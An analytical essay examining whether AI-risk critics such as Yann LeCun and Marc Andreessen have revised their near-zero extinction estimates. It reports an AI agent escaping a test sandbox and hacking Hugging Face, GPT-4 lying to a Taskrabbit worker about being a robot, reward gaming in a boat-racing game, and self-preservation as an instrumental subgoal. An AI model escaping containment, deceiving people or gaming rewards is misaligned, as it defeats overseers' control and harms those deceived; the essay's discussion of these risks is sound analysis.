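# Have Prominent Critics Who Put the Risk of AI Catastrophe Near Zero Changed Their Estimates?

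## What a near-zero estimate is and how a change in one would show

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Programmers and bloggers interested in AI risk were the first to use the term, apparently in a 2009 blog comment. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and several eminent scientists started to warn about the technology. Estimates since then have ranged from zero to above 99%. Two critics are well known for estimates at the bottom of that range. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, has put the chance below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put it at zero. Neither appears to have published an upward revision.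 Some people who started with low but less extreme estimates have raised them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went up to 3% in 2025, and the streamer and political commentator Destiny raised his estimate at the end of a debate in February 2026.

LeCun's answers from the autumn of 2026 give no sign of a change. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 1 October that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Eleven days later, at an event in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and argued against slowing development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He gave no new probability in either remark, so his conclusion has clearly held, but the remarks don't establish that his estimate is still 0.01%.

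### What the number covers

A near-zero estimate is a stated probability below about 1%, or a comparison or phrase that plainly implies one. In 2023, for example, the American software engineer Grady Booch likened the chance of doom to that of all the oxygen in his room drifting into a corner and suffocating him. The 1% line is a convention. Whether someone says 0.8% or 1.2% matters much less than the event, the deadline and the assumptions behind the figure, because two people who expect the same future can give very different numbers.

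A p(doom) estimate depends on which event it covers. "Doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of disaster, from people using AI to build weapons to systems slipping out of human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Extinction means the death of every human, while a catastrophe is a very large disaster that some people may survive. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance at about 50% that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He also put the chance of extinction at about 20%. Either figure could be reported as his p(doom). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is also broader than extinction.

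A critic can put the risk of extinction near zero and still worry about other harms from AI. The journalist Franzen (2026) takes roughly this position in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He fears people using AI to oppress and kill other people more than he fears AI killing everyone. So a critic with a near-zero extinction estimate who later says that AI could do terrible damage has not necessarily changed that estimate.

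Deadlines matter as much. In September 2026, the engineer known as 15, who founded the website 15.ai, put the chance that humans will be extinct by 2100 because of AI at less than 1%. Other people answer for the next decade or the next hundred years, or name no period at all. If the risk were spread evenly over time, a 5% chance of extinction over a century would amount to about 0.5% in the first ten years, since 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.95. Someone who says "below 1% by 2036" might therefore agree with someone who says "5% by 2126". Similarly, a 10% risk per decade compounds to about 65% over a century. Few people expect the risk to be spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how much two answers can differ because of their deadlines alone.

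Then there are the assumptions. A conditional estimate takes something as given first. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave a figure of 50% in October 2026 on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. An unconditional estimate has to count the futures in which nobody does. If S stands for "someone builds superintelligence within the period", the two connect like this:

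P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom, given S) + P(not S) × P(doom, given not S)

A critic could accept Irving's 50% but give superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving this century and see no danger of extinction from anything weaker. That critic's unconditional estimate would be 0.5%, which is near zero, and the disagreement with Irving would be only about whether superintelligence is coming. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, also disputes whether it is coming. He calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026).

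Some estimates depend on what people decide to do. According to the summary of a November interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year, on the current trajectory and without any slowdown. If the companies slowed down, he could give a lower number without having changed his mind. His forecast is about capability rather than doom, but the same caution applies to both.

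An estimate can also appear to change when a person gives their own independent impression at one time and a figure that accounts for other people's views at another. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize, put his own independent impression above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate at 10–20%. A reader who saw the higher figure one year and the lower one the next would wrongly think he had sharply lowered his estimate.

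### Four ways an answer can change

A revision is a change in the stated number, or an open statement that the speaker's view of the risk has risen or fallen. The clearest evidence is a pair of dated answers to the same question, with the same event, deadline and assumptions. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and is worried about the risk, put it above 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. Dated evidence that an estimate has stayed the same is rarer. The engineer 15 provided some on 9 September 2026, writing that a p(doom) below 1% had not changed much despite an AI-found proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. 15 called the proof "awesome" but decided that it did not bear on extinction.

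A move to a range or a conditional statement is harder to interpret. A critic who used to say 0% and now says "somewhere between 0 and 5%" has conceded something, because the old answer ruled out 5%. But a critic who used to say "below 1%" and now says that a carelessly built superintelligence would be dangerous may have conceded nothing, since the old figure could have rested on the belief that nobody will build one. The only way to tell is to compare the wording of the two statements. Vague phrases are also hard to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described his p(doom) as big enough to take seriously. If a critic replaced a zero with a phrase like that, we would know that the estimate was no longer zero, but little else.

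A critic changes argument when they keep their conclusion but give new reasons for it. For example, a critic might say in 2023 that AI is harmless because it cannot carry out a long plan, and in 2026, when it can, that it is harmless because engineers can confine it. The newer reason may be good, but losing the older one should still raise the critic's estimate, unless they already held the newer one in 2023. Showing a change of argument requires two dated statements of the critic's reasons, read with some charity, because interviewers cut answers and few people list every reason they have.

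Disengagement means that a critic who once addressed the question stops doing so or declines to give a number. A record of the critic refusing to answer when asked would be good evidence of this, and a long run of public talk about AI that avoids the subject would be some evidence. Turning down an invitation would not be, because the critic may still answer the question in another format. The psychologist Steven Pinker declined to debate the blogger Scott Alexander in person in the autumn of 2026, but, as Alexander (2026) acknowledges in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he replied with an open letter giving his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous.

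If a critic has not published a revised estimate, that is fairly strong evidence that they haven't announced a change of mind, but only weak evidence that they haven't privately had one. Critics have no duty to update their estimates in public, and reporters tend to ask for one when there is news. A critic who has quietly gone from 0.01% to 2% looks the same in the public record as one who has not thought about the question since 2023. Well-known people also make many of their comments about AI on podcasts, where a passing remark is easy to miss. Another problem is that people misdate old estimates when they copy them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave an estimate of 5–50% in a written interview in May 2011, but it circulates with a date of May 2025. A reader who trusted the later date would think that Legg had arrived at that range after looking at the systems of 2025.

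### Whose answers count

To count as a case, a critic must have made a dated public statement implying that the risk is negligible, and at least one later statement that can be compared with it. Where no later statement was found, a documented search for one is used instead. The cases are LeCun, Andreessen, Pinker, Booch, and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Arvind Narayanan. Marcus, whose view has been less extreme, is included for comparison, as are three scientists who grew more worried (Scott Aaronson, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter) and a group of sceptical forecasters whose estimates researchers recorded twice.

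Many people who dismiss the risk fall outside the rule. President Donald Trump said "No, I don't have any" when asked on 10 September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A single answer cannot show whether his view has changed. Jordan has disputed the debate's vocabulary for years, but an objection to a word is hard to convert into a probability that could later change.

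The rule also biases the sample, probably toward the people least likely to change their estimates. People become famous for saying "zero" partly because they are sure of it and willing to repeat it in public. Their behavior after 2023 is a poor guide to that of the many researchers who hold a low estimate but have never stated it publicly.

### What the critics were responding to

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI, Hinton and Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sceptics answered that AI had missed earlier milestones, such as self-driving cars, and that the companies stood to gain if the public thought their products immensely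 powerful. The statement contains no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 90%. It showed critics what eminent colleagues believed, but gave those who already thought these colleagues mistaken no new fact to consider.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its agents, a program that pursues a task over many steps on its own, had escaped from a closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had described the attack the week before, before it knew which model was responsible. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". According to Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the company concluded that it had to improve its model's alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches what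 its makers intend) as well as its safeguards and monitoring during tests.

LeCun accepts the second half of that diagnosis but rejects the first. He told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run tests. Nobody in this dispute denies what happened, but they disagree about whether it is evidence about the model or about the company's security. LeCun thinks it has hardly any bearing on extinction. There is some support for his view, since this was a security test and the model was there to find weaknesses. Even so, an agent got out of a container that its makers had relied on, so any argument for a near-zero estimate that depends on containment is now harder to make.

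The most prominent episode came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th and accused AI companies, in a post on X, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views within two days. Axios noted that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before extinction became a mainstream subject.

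Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

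Marcus rejected it too, on 10 September. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he specifically denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and accepts that the technology carries many real risks. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so someone could agree with Marcus about 2030 and still regard Hubinger's figure as possible.

Coxon and Hubinger were reporting what people inside the laboratories believe, and much of that was already public. Hinton's 10–20% dates from 2024, and Amodei had given his 25% a year before Coxon resigned. The September statements were blunter and, in Coxon's case, came with some sign of sincerity. Jordan suspects that young people who resign in this way only claim to be giving up money, because they already hold their stock options. Coxon says he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. If that is right, it weakens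 the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value. But sincere people can be wrong about the odds, and a critic who distrusts the laboratories' judgement could accept that Coxon is honest without changing their estimate.

Calls to slow down followed within days. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks has time to catch up. He wrote that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since roughly the summer. He openly changed his mind about policy, but this is not a revision in the sense used for the critics, because a person can decide that the same risk calls for more caution. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*,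 reported that the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call by the Monday. In November Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, argued that the laboratories should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the files that make up a trained system) from theft.

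## Yann LeCun: below 0.01%, then “zero concerns”

LeCun is probably the most quoted scientist among those who dismiss the extinction risk, but the two phrases usually attributed to him are both unreliable. The 0.01% figure seems to be someone else's rendering of a comparison he once made. "Zero concerns" comes from an interview Forlini published in October 2026, whose headline applies the phrase to human extinction. In the text, it describes his attitude to the recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of tests, and on extinction he says only that he isn't worried "at all". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, keeps the two answers separate. Both answers are dismissive, so the headline doesn't misrepresent his overall view, but its "zero" is not a new estimate.

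He had taken much the same line since 2023. That spring, more than a thousand technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, and LeCun argued online with people who feared the technology. He wrote that year that AI systems would want to dominate humans only if someone designed them to, and that engineers would obviously design them not to. At worst, he thought, nobody would work out how to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. He also told Scott Aaronson that neither Hinton nor Bengio saw any significant probability that AI would kill everyone. Both men signed the Statement on AI Risk at the end of May, but LeCun's view did not change.

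On 13 June 2023, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but that this was many years off, that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe, and that it would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then, he argued, because the turbojet hadn't been invented, and engineers later made turbojets very reliable. At Meta's event that day, he also said that people are "not stupid enough" to hand unlimited power to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Fortune, 2023).

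Nine days later LeCun took part in the Munk Debate, a Canadian public debating series, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it for different reasons. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, describes Mitchell as holding that no AI capable of posing such a threat would arrive in the foreseeable future. LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive in five to twenty years, through research like his own, but that it posed no existential risk because people would work out how to control it.

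Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who supports the motion, compares this to two views of fire in a city. An outside observer can call the danger small because fires rarely spread through whole cities, but the head of the fire department, whose work keeps them from spreading, has to treat the danger as very serious. LeCun's low estimate is like the outsider's because it takes into account the safety work he expects other people to do. Someone who feared AI much more could agree with him about what would happen if that work succeeded.

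### Where the 0.01% came from

The debate is also the likely source of the asteroid comparison. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a blog post about the event, includes a table of the speakers' positions as the blogger understood them. It lists LeCun's probability of an existential risk as "As small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid". This is a paraphrase, so even the comparison may not be in his exact words.

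In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article doesn't quote him, and it refers readers to a list for other people's figures. One such list is the *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. It describes LeCun's estimate as "less likely than an asteroid" and ranks him last among the people, above only the yearly risk of a shark attack. PauseAI gives a percentage and a source link for its entries, so whoever added LeCun's had a reason to turn a comparison into a number. Neither TechRadar nor PauseAI shows him giving the number himself. Most probably, he compared AI to an asteroid in 2023, a list-maker converted this into "below 0.01%", and journalists repeated it. The wording of the comparison also changed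 at some point, from "as small as" to "less likely than".

The conversion was loose. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million. A rough check gives a similar answer. The impact that killed off the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, and if such impacts happen once every 66 million years, the chance is about one in 660,000 per century. Ord's number is a little lower, partly because astronomers have now found nearly all the largest asteroids that come near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it.

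A 0.01% chance is one in 10,000, a hundred times Ord's estimate. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction corresponds to an average of 800,000 deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. The two figures don't contradict each other, since "below 0.01%" is only an upper limit, and both are far below the 1% line for a near-zero estimate. But the gap affects what would count as a revision. If LeCun now put the chance at one in 100,000, he would seem to have lowered the published figure but would actually have raised the asteroid figure tenfold.

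He probably had no such calculation in mind. People mention asteroids to mean "too unlikely to bother about", and he gave no time period. The safest reading of his 2023 position is that he put the risk near zero without giving a number.

### From "complete B.S." to Seoul

By October 2024 LeCun was using stronger language. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he said this was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. His reasons concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word in a text. He said they lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and any understanding of the physical world, and were not as smart as a house cat. He argued that fluent language misleads people because they are used to thinking that anyone who speaks well is clever.

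In 2025 he sounded more hopeful about AI in general. He thought human-level AI could arrive in five to ten years, though probably through designs other than language models, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a session he gave that year. He repeated his doubts about language models at Davos in January 2026, saying they would never reach humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In May he told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and would not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". He added that AI researchers had a long history of being too optimistic about when machines would overtake people.

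He also told Axios that extinction fears were "extremely destructive", because some high-school students were depressed after reading that AI would end humanity. This may well be true, and it is a reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

LeCun came closest to giving a new probability in September 2026, when Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Taken literally, this is a much weaker claim than the one about the asteroid. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the century, a thousand times his figure for asteroids. A war that killed hundreds of millions without ending civilisation is even more likely. Someone who gave a nuclear holocaust a 5% chance this century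 could call AI doom "a lot less likely" and mean 0.1%.

Still, this isn't a revision. Anyone who thinks AI is less dangerous than asteroids must also think it less dangerous than nuclear war, so LeCun could have held both views at once. Axios doesn't date the remark and prints it alongside some older estimates. He may have chosen a milder comparison because the asteroid one no longer seemed right to him, but a reporter may simply have asked him about nuclear weapons. He is also still willing to estimate the risk. He called the number a wild guess but gave one anyway, as Hinton does in the same article.

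LeCun gave his two most recent answers in October, first to Forlini and then to reporters in Seoul. He told Forlini that the rogue-agent incidents were "totally preventable" and that AI executives' talk of extinction was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He also accused people in AI safety of having an agenda, meaning effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that has paid much attention to risks from AI. In Seoul, 박 reports, he said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over.

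### The argument and the replies to it

LeCun's argument begins with motives. He told Taylor's audience in Paris that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". He argues that people compete for power, but a machine has no reason to unless somebody gives it one, and that intelligence alone doesn't create that motive. Even among people, he argues, the smartest aren't always in charge. Gary Marcus disagrees with most of the argument but agrees with that last point.

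Hinton replies that an AI doesn't need a wish to dominate to be dangerous. He says in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it may work out subgoals on the way that lead it to want to get rid of people. Staying switched on is an obvious subgoal, since a system can't finish its task once it's switched off. Gaining access to more computers is another. Both would be useful for almost any goal, including a harmless one.

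LeCun's own explanation of the Hugging Face hack, that the agents did as people had asked, fits this reply fairly well. If he is right, agents with no wish for power broke into another company's computers because it helped with the job, which is the kind of behaviour Hinton describes. Hacking a website is a long way from killing everyone, and the incident doesn't show that an AI would go that far. But it does make an AI's lack of desire to dominate much less reassuring.

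The part of LeCun's argument about language models has held up least well. In his 2025 session, he listed two limits: a language model spends the same amount of computation on every response regardless of difficulty, and it can't think at length about a hard problem. By then companies were already selling models that worked through a problem in many written steps before answering, and in 2026 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. He has adjusted to some of this. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in 2026, he called language models superhuman at translation and some coding but insisted that they offered no path to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In Seoul he went a little further, making an exception for mathematics and software development when he said that today's AI merely replays the knowledge humans have accumulated.

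The exception for software is a problem for LeCun's argument. An AI that escaped human control would do so through software, at least at first, by copying itself, breaking into systems or hiding its activity, none of which requires understanding how a cup falls off a table. LeCun is more convincing when he doubts that such a system could build factories or run a power station, and a plan to kill everyone would presumably have to involve the physical world at some point. But the AI could get people who understand the physical world to do that part, by paying or deceiving them.

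He has also argued that the missing understanding is itself a danger. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions, and that acting in this way "might be dangerous". He was making a case for his own kind of AI, and he presumably meant accidents rather than extinction. He has thus used the same shortcoming to argue both that AI is too weak to take over and that it is unsafe to use. Both claims can be true of present systems, but they tell us little about the better ones he wants to build.

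The next argument is that AI will improve gradually, so people will see dangerous behaviour while it is still weak enough to correct, and can stop. This works well against the idea of a program that becomes all-powerful overnight, but less well against a change that takes a few years. It also depends on people acting on the warning. LeCun's position in Paris was that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". But when Hubinger gave his warning in September 2026, his own company was still building more powerful AI. He may be wrong about the danger, but he is a clear counterexample to the claim that people who believe a system is unsafe will not build it. Axios lists some of the pressures to keep building, including investors, rival companies and Chinese developers who give their models away.

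The turbojet comparison has a similar weakness. Engineers made jet aircraft safe partly by studying the ones that crashed. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. The same method would probably work for most AI accidents, but it can't work for extinction, because no one would be left to investigate.

That leaves the guardrails, which carry most of the weight. LeCun wants to replace language models with what he calls objective-driven AI, and set out a design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In outline, the system has a world model, which predicts what will happen if it takes a given series of actions, and it scores each predicted result. If s is the present situation, a is a possible plan and W(s, a) is the predicted result, the system picks the plan that makes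 this sum as small as possible:

T(W(s, a)) + G(W(s, a))

T measures how far the result falls short of the task, and G is a penalty for breaking a guardrail, such as a rule against hurting people. The engineers fix G in advance. This system would check every plan against the rules before acting. If that worked, it would be a real improvement over a chatbot, which has only a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

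Byrnes thinks that it would not work, and that LeCun's design would produce AIs that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity. He calls this probably the biggest reason that he and LeCun disagree. The formula shows part of the difficulty. Somebody has to write G so that it penalises every result people would object to, including those nobody has thought of, and W has to predict those results correctly. A powerful planner searches a huge number of plans for the one with the lowest score. If G fails to penalise a harmful plan, or W fails to predict its harm, the plan will get a low score and the search will tend to find it. Better engineering could shrink these gaps, but no one has shown that it can close them for a system more capable than its designers.

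LeCun also argues that good people will use their powerful AIs to stop bad people's AIs. As Byrnes points out, this assumes the good people already know how to keep a powerful AI under control.

Marcus made a more general criticism in *p(doom)* in 2023. He wrote that LeCun's conclusion that humans will always set the agenda might be true, but that LeCun had assumed it rather than argued for it. Everybody wants AI that is brilliant but has no ambition to take charge. The question is whether anyone can build it, and Marcus thought LeCun gave no hint of how.

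That is slightly unfair, since the 2022 paper is at least a hint. LeCun's assurances about off switches and sandboxes are also factual claims that could be false, so the argument as a whole isn't circular. But Marcus is right about the most important step. Even if everything else in the argument is correct, the risk is negligible only if the guardrails hold. LeCun supports that claim with a design that nobody has tested at human level and an analogy with jet engines. These may be good reasons to expect the guardrails to work, but they don't justify being 99.99% sure.

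### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun made his best-known statements about AI risk while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The company was building large language models and releasing them for free, so fear of AI and the rules it might lead to threatened its plans. Marcus asked at the time whether Meta would build a safer AI if a less safe one made more money.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 because staying had become "politically difficult", according to The Decoder. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, builds world models, which learn from video and spatial data as well as text. He is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, who came from the health-technology company Nabla, is chief executive. Smith (2025) reported that Nabla would get first access to AMI's technology. Knees and Holtermann (2026) reported in *The entire industry is digging the same trench* that AMI announced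 €890 million in its first funding round in March 2026.

LeCun's view that language models are a dead end was inconvenient at Meta, which had spent heavily on them, but he held it there anyway. At AMI, it is the reason for investing in the company. His view that AI won't kill everyone was convenient in both jobs, because both employers wanted to build very capable AI without much interference. Keeping that view when he moved to AMI is therefore only weak evidence that he holds it for disinterested reasons. LeCun tells people to ignore the chiefs of AI companies because they have "a vested interest" in the power of their products. The same objection applies to him as chairman of a company whose rivals all sell language models. It doesn't show that he is insincere, since people who are sure of an idea often start companies based on it.

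AMI also makes it harder to rely on the argument that current AI is too weak to be a threat. The Decoder describes AMI's models as able to plan, reason and retain information over time, with early versions due within a year and full-scale ones a few years later. In 2024, LeCun called talk of a threat "complete B.S." because AI lacked those abilities. If AMI succeeds, that reason will no longer hold, and he will have only his argument about guardrails.

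### What moved, and whether the estimate is now conditional

LeCun's expected date for human-level AI has moved less than his tone suggests. Five to twenty years from the Munk Debate means 2028 to 2043, and five to ten years from 2025 means 2030 to 2035, which lies inside the earlier range. His "quite a while" in May 2026 referred to the tools that other companies are building, so it need not contradict either range. LeCun can't base a near-zero estimate of catastrophe on doubt that superintelligence will arrive, because he gives these dates and has said there is "no question" that machines will outsmart people. If he gave superintelligence even a 50% chance this century, an overall estimate of 0.01% would require the chance of doom, given superintelligence, to be no more than 0.02%. To match Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids, it would have to be no more than one in 500,000.

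LeCun now thinks much less of the people in charge. In 2023 he said that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe and that nobody was stupid enough to skip proper testing in sandboxes. In 2026 he said that the sandboxes were "horribly designed" and that many laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Strictly speaking, his earlier prediction held, because OpenAI was testing its agents when they got out. But he had offered the sandbox as a reason not to worry, and he now says that one of the world's leading AI companies can't build a good one. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made almost the same criticism that week and gave it as a main reason why AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun draws the opposite conclusion, that a preventable failure is nothing to fear, but this follows only if someone prevents the next one.

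In Seoul he said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if people set appropriate safety standards. This could be the beginning of a conditional estimate, but it isn't one yet, because he gave no probability and compared AI with a technology whose accidents kill hundreds of people at most. He stated good behaviour as a requirement this time, whereas in 2023 he had taken it for granted, saying that people would not build AI they knew to be unsafe.

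If the standards are missing or fail in one future out of five, the chance of extinction in those futures must be below 0.05% for the overall chance to stay below 0.01%, even if the chance is zero in all the others. So LeCun must believe either that the standards are almost certain to hold, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the laboratories, or that even careless development would hardly ever end in extinction. His statement in Seoul that an AI takeover cannot happen suggests the second. In that case, the standards are meant to prevent ordinary accidents, and his denial of the extinction risk is as unconditional as it was in Paris.

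## Marc Andreessen: zero

Unlike LeCun's 0.01%, Andreessen's zero seems to be his own number. Lists of p(doom) values take it from *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a *New Yorker* article about people around San Francisco who fear AI and the people who mock them. Marantz reports that Andreessen added "E/acc" and "p(Doom) = 0" to his profile on X. Marantz mentions this just after an essay Andreessen published in June 2023, so he probably made the change between then and March 2024, when the article came out. One widely used list dates the estimate to 19 June 2024, but that appears to be the day an editor looked up the article.

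Andreessen's social media profile was too short to give a deadline or define doom, and it was partly a show of support for "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a half-joking movement whose members want AI to develop as fast as possible. Still, he probably meant the number, because it follows from his argument. He thinks the fear of AI killing everyone is a category error, meaning that it attributes to AI a trait AI can't have, and that would make the chance zero rather than just small.

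### Code that cannot want anything

He set out the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words published on 6 June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). So he was trying to influence policy as well as to settle whether AI is dangerous.

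Andreessen argues that AI is mathematics and code running on computers that people build, own, use and control. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to. In his view, AI didn't evolve, isn't alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will, so it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone.

This resembles LeCun's argument that machines lack the human urge to dominate, but Andreessen goes further and writes that AI doesn't have goals at all. LeCun thinks AI will have goals and that engineers will choose them well, and his proposed design works by pursuing objectives. If that design worked even moderately well, it would be a machine that pursued goals without being alive, and Andreessen's argument would fail as he wrote it.

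The usual reply is that "want" has two meanings. It can mean feeling a desire, which today's AI may well never do. It can also mean choosing actions that bring about a certain result, and trying another way when something blocks the first. A toaster doesn't want anything in this second sense, since it heats up the same way whether or not there is bread in it. But a chess program, though it isn't alive and has no feelings about winning, looks for another attack when its opponent stops the first.

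Andreessen uses words in this looser way himself when, in the same essay, he promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". The literary critic Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, calls this a bait and switch, because Andreessen credits AI with human virtues when he praises it but treats it as only code when someone fears it. Andreessen could answer that a program can behave compassionately without feeling anything, but then it could also behave ruthlessly in the same way.

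The point about evolution is better, because it gives a reason to expect AI to differ from animals. But evolution isn't the only process that produces goal-seeking behaviour. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to earn a higher score, and the result may not be what they had in mind. Marantz describes a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a model to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points and assumed it would try to finish the race. Instead it found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, collecting points while repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats.

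He also describes a test of GPT-4 before its release. A Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, blocked the model from a website, so it hired a gig worker on Taskrabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, and then claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had asked it to reason out loud and were looking for bad behavior, and lying to a worker is far less serious than killing everyone. But the model deceived a person because that helped with its task, and this explanation doesn't require the model to be alive.

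Andreessen could say that neither system had a goal and that both simply ran their code. In that case, no behaviour, however purposeful, would count as an AI wanting something. His claim would then be true by definition, but it wouldn't support an estimate of zero because it wouldn't predict what AI will do. To support that estimate, he needs to predict that AI won't behave as though it had goals, and chess programs were already behaving that way decades before he wrote the essay.

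None of this shows that the risk is large. To kill everyone, an AI would need both the ability and a goal that led it to do so, and people would have to fail to stop it. Someone could reasonably think all of that very unlikely, but they would have to argue from what AI can do and how well people can control it. Andreessen mostly takes the control for granted. He writes that people own AI and control it, as if owning it guaranteed control. OpenAI owned the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but wasn't controlling it at the time.

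Later in the essay, while arguing against restrictions on what AI may say, he says AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". If people come to depend on AI that much, a mistake in its goals would matter far more than a fault in a toaster.

### The danger he accepts

Andreessen discusses five risks in the essay. He rejects the claims that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things, including making a bioweapon. He then adds what he calls the single greatest risk of AI, which is that China will come to dominate the technology and spread its use for controlling people.

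This makes it important to know what the zero covers. Marantz defines p(doom) as the chance that AI smarter than people would kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. Other definitions include disasters that people cause with AI. On a broad definition, leaving aside any overlap between the cases, the total is roughly:

P(doom) = P(AI causes it without anyone intending it) + P(people cause it using AI)

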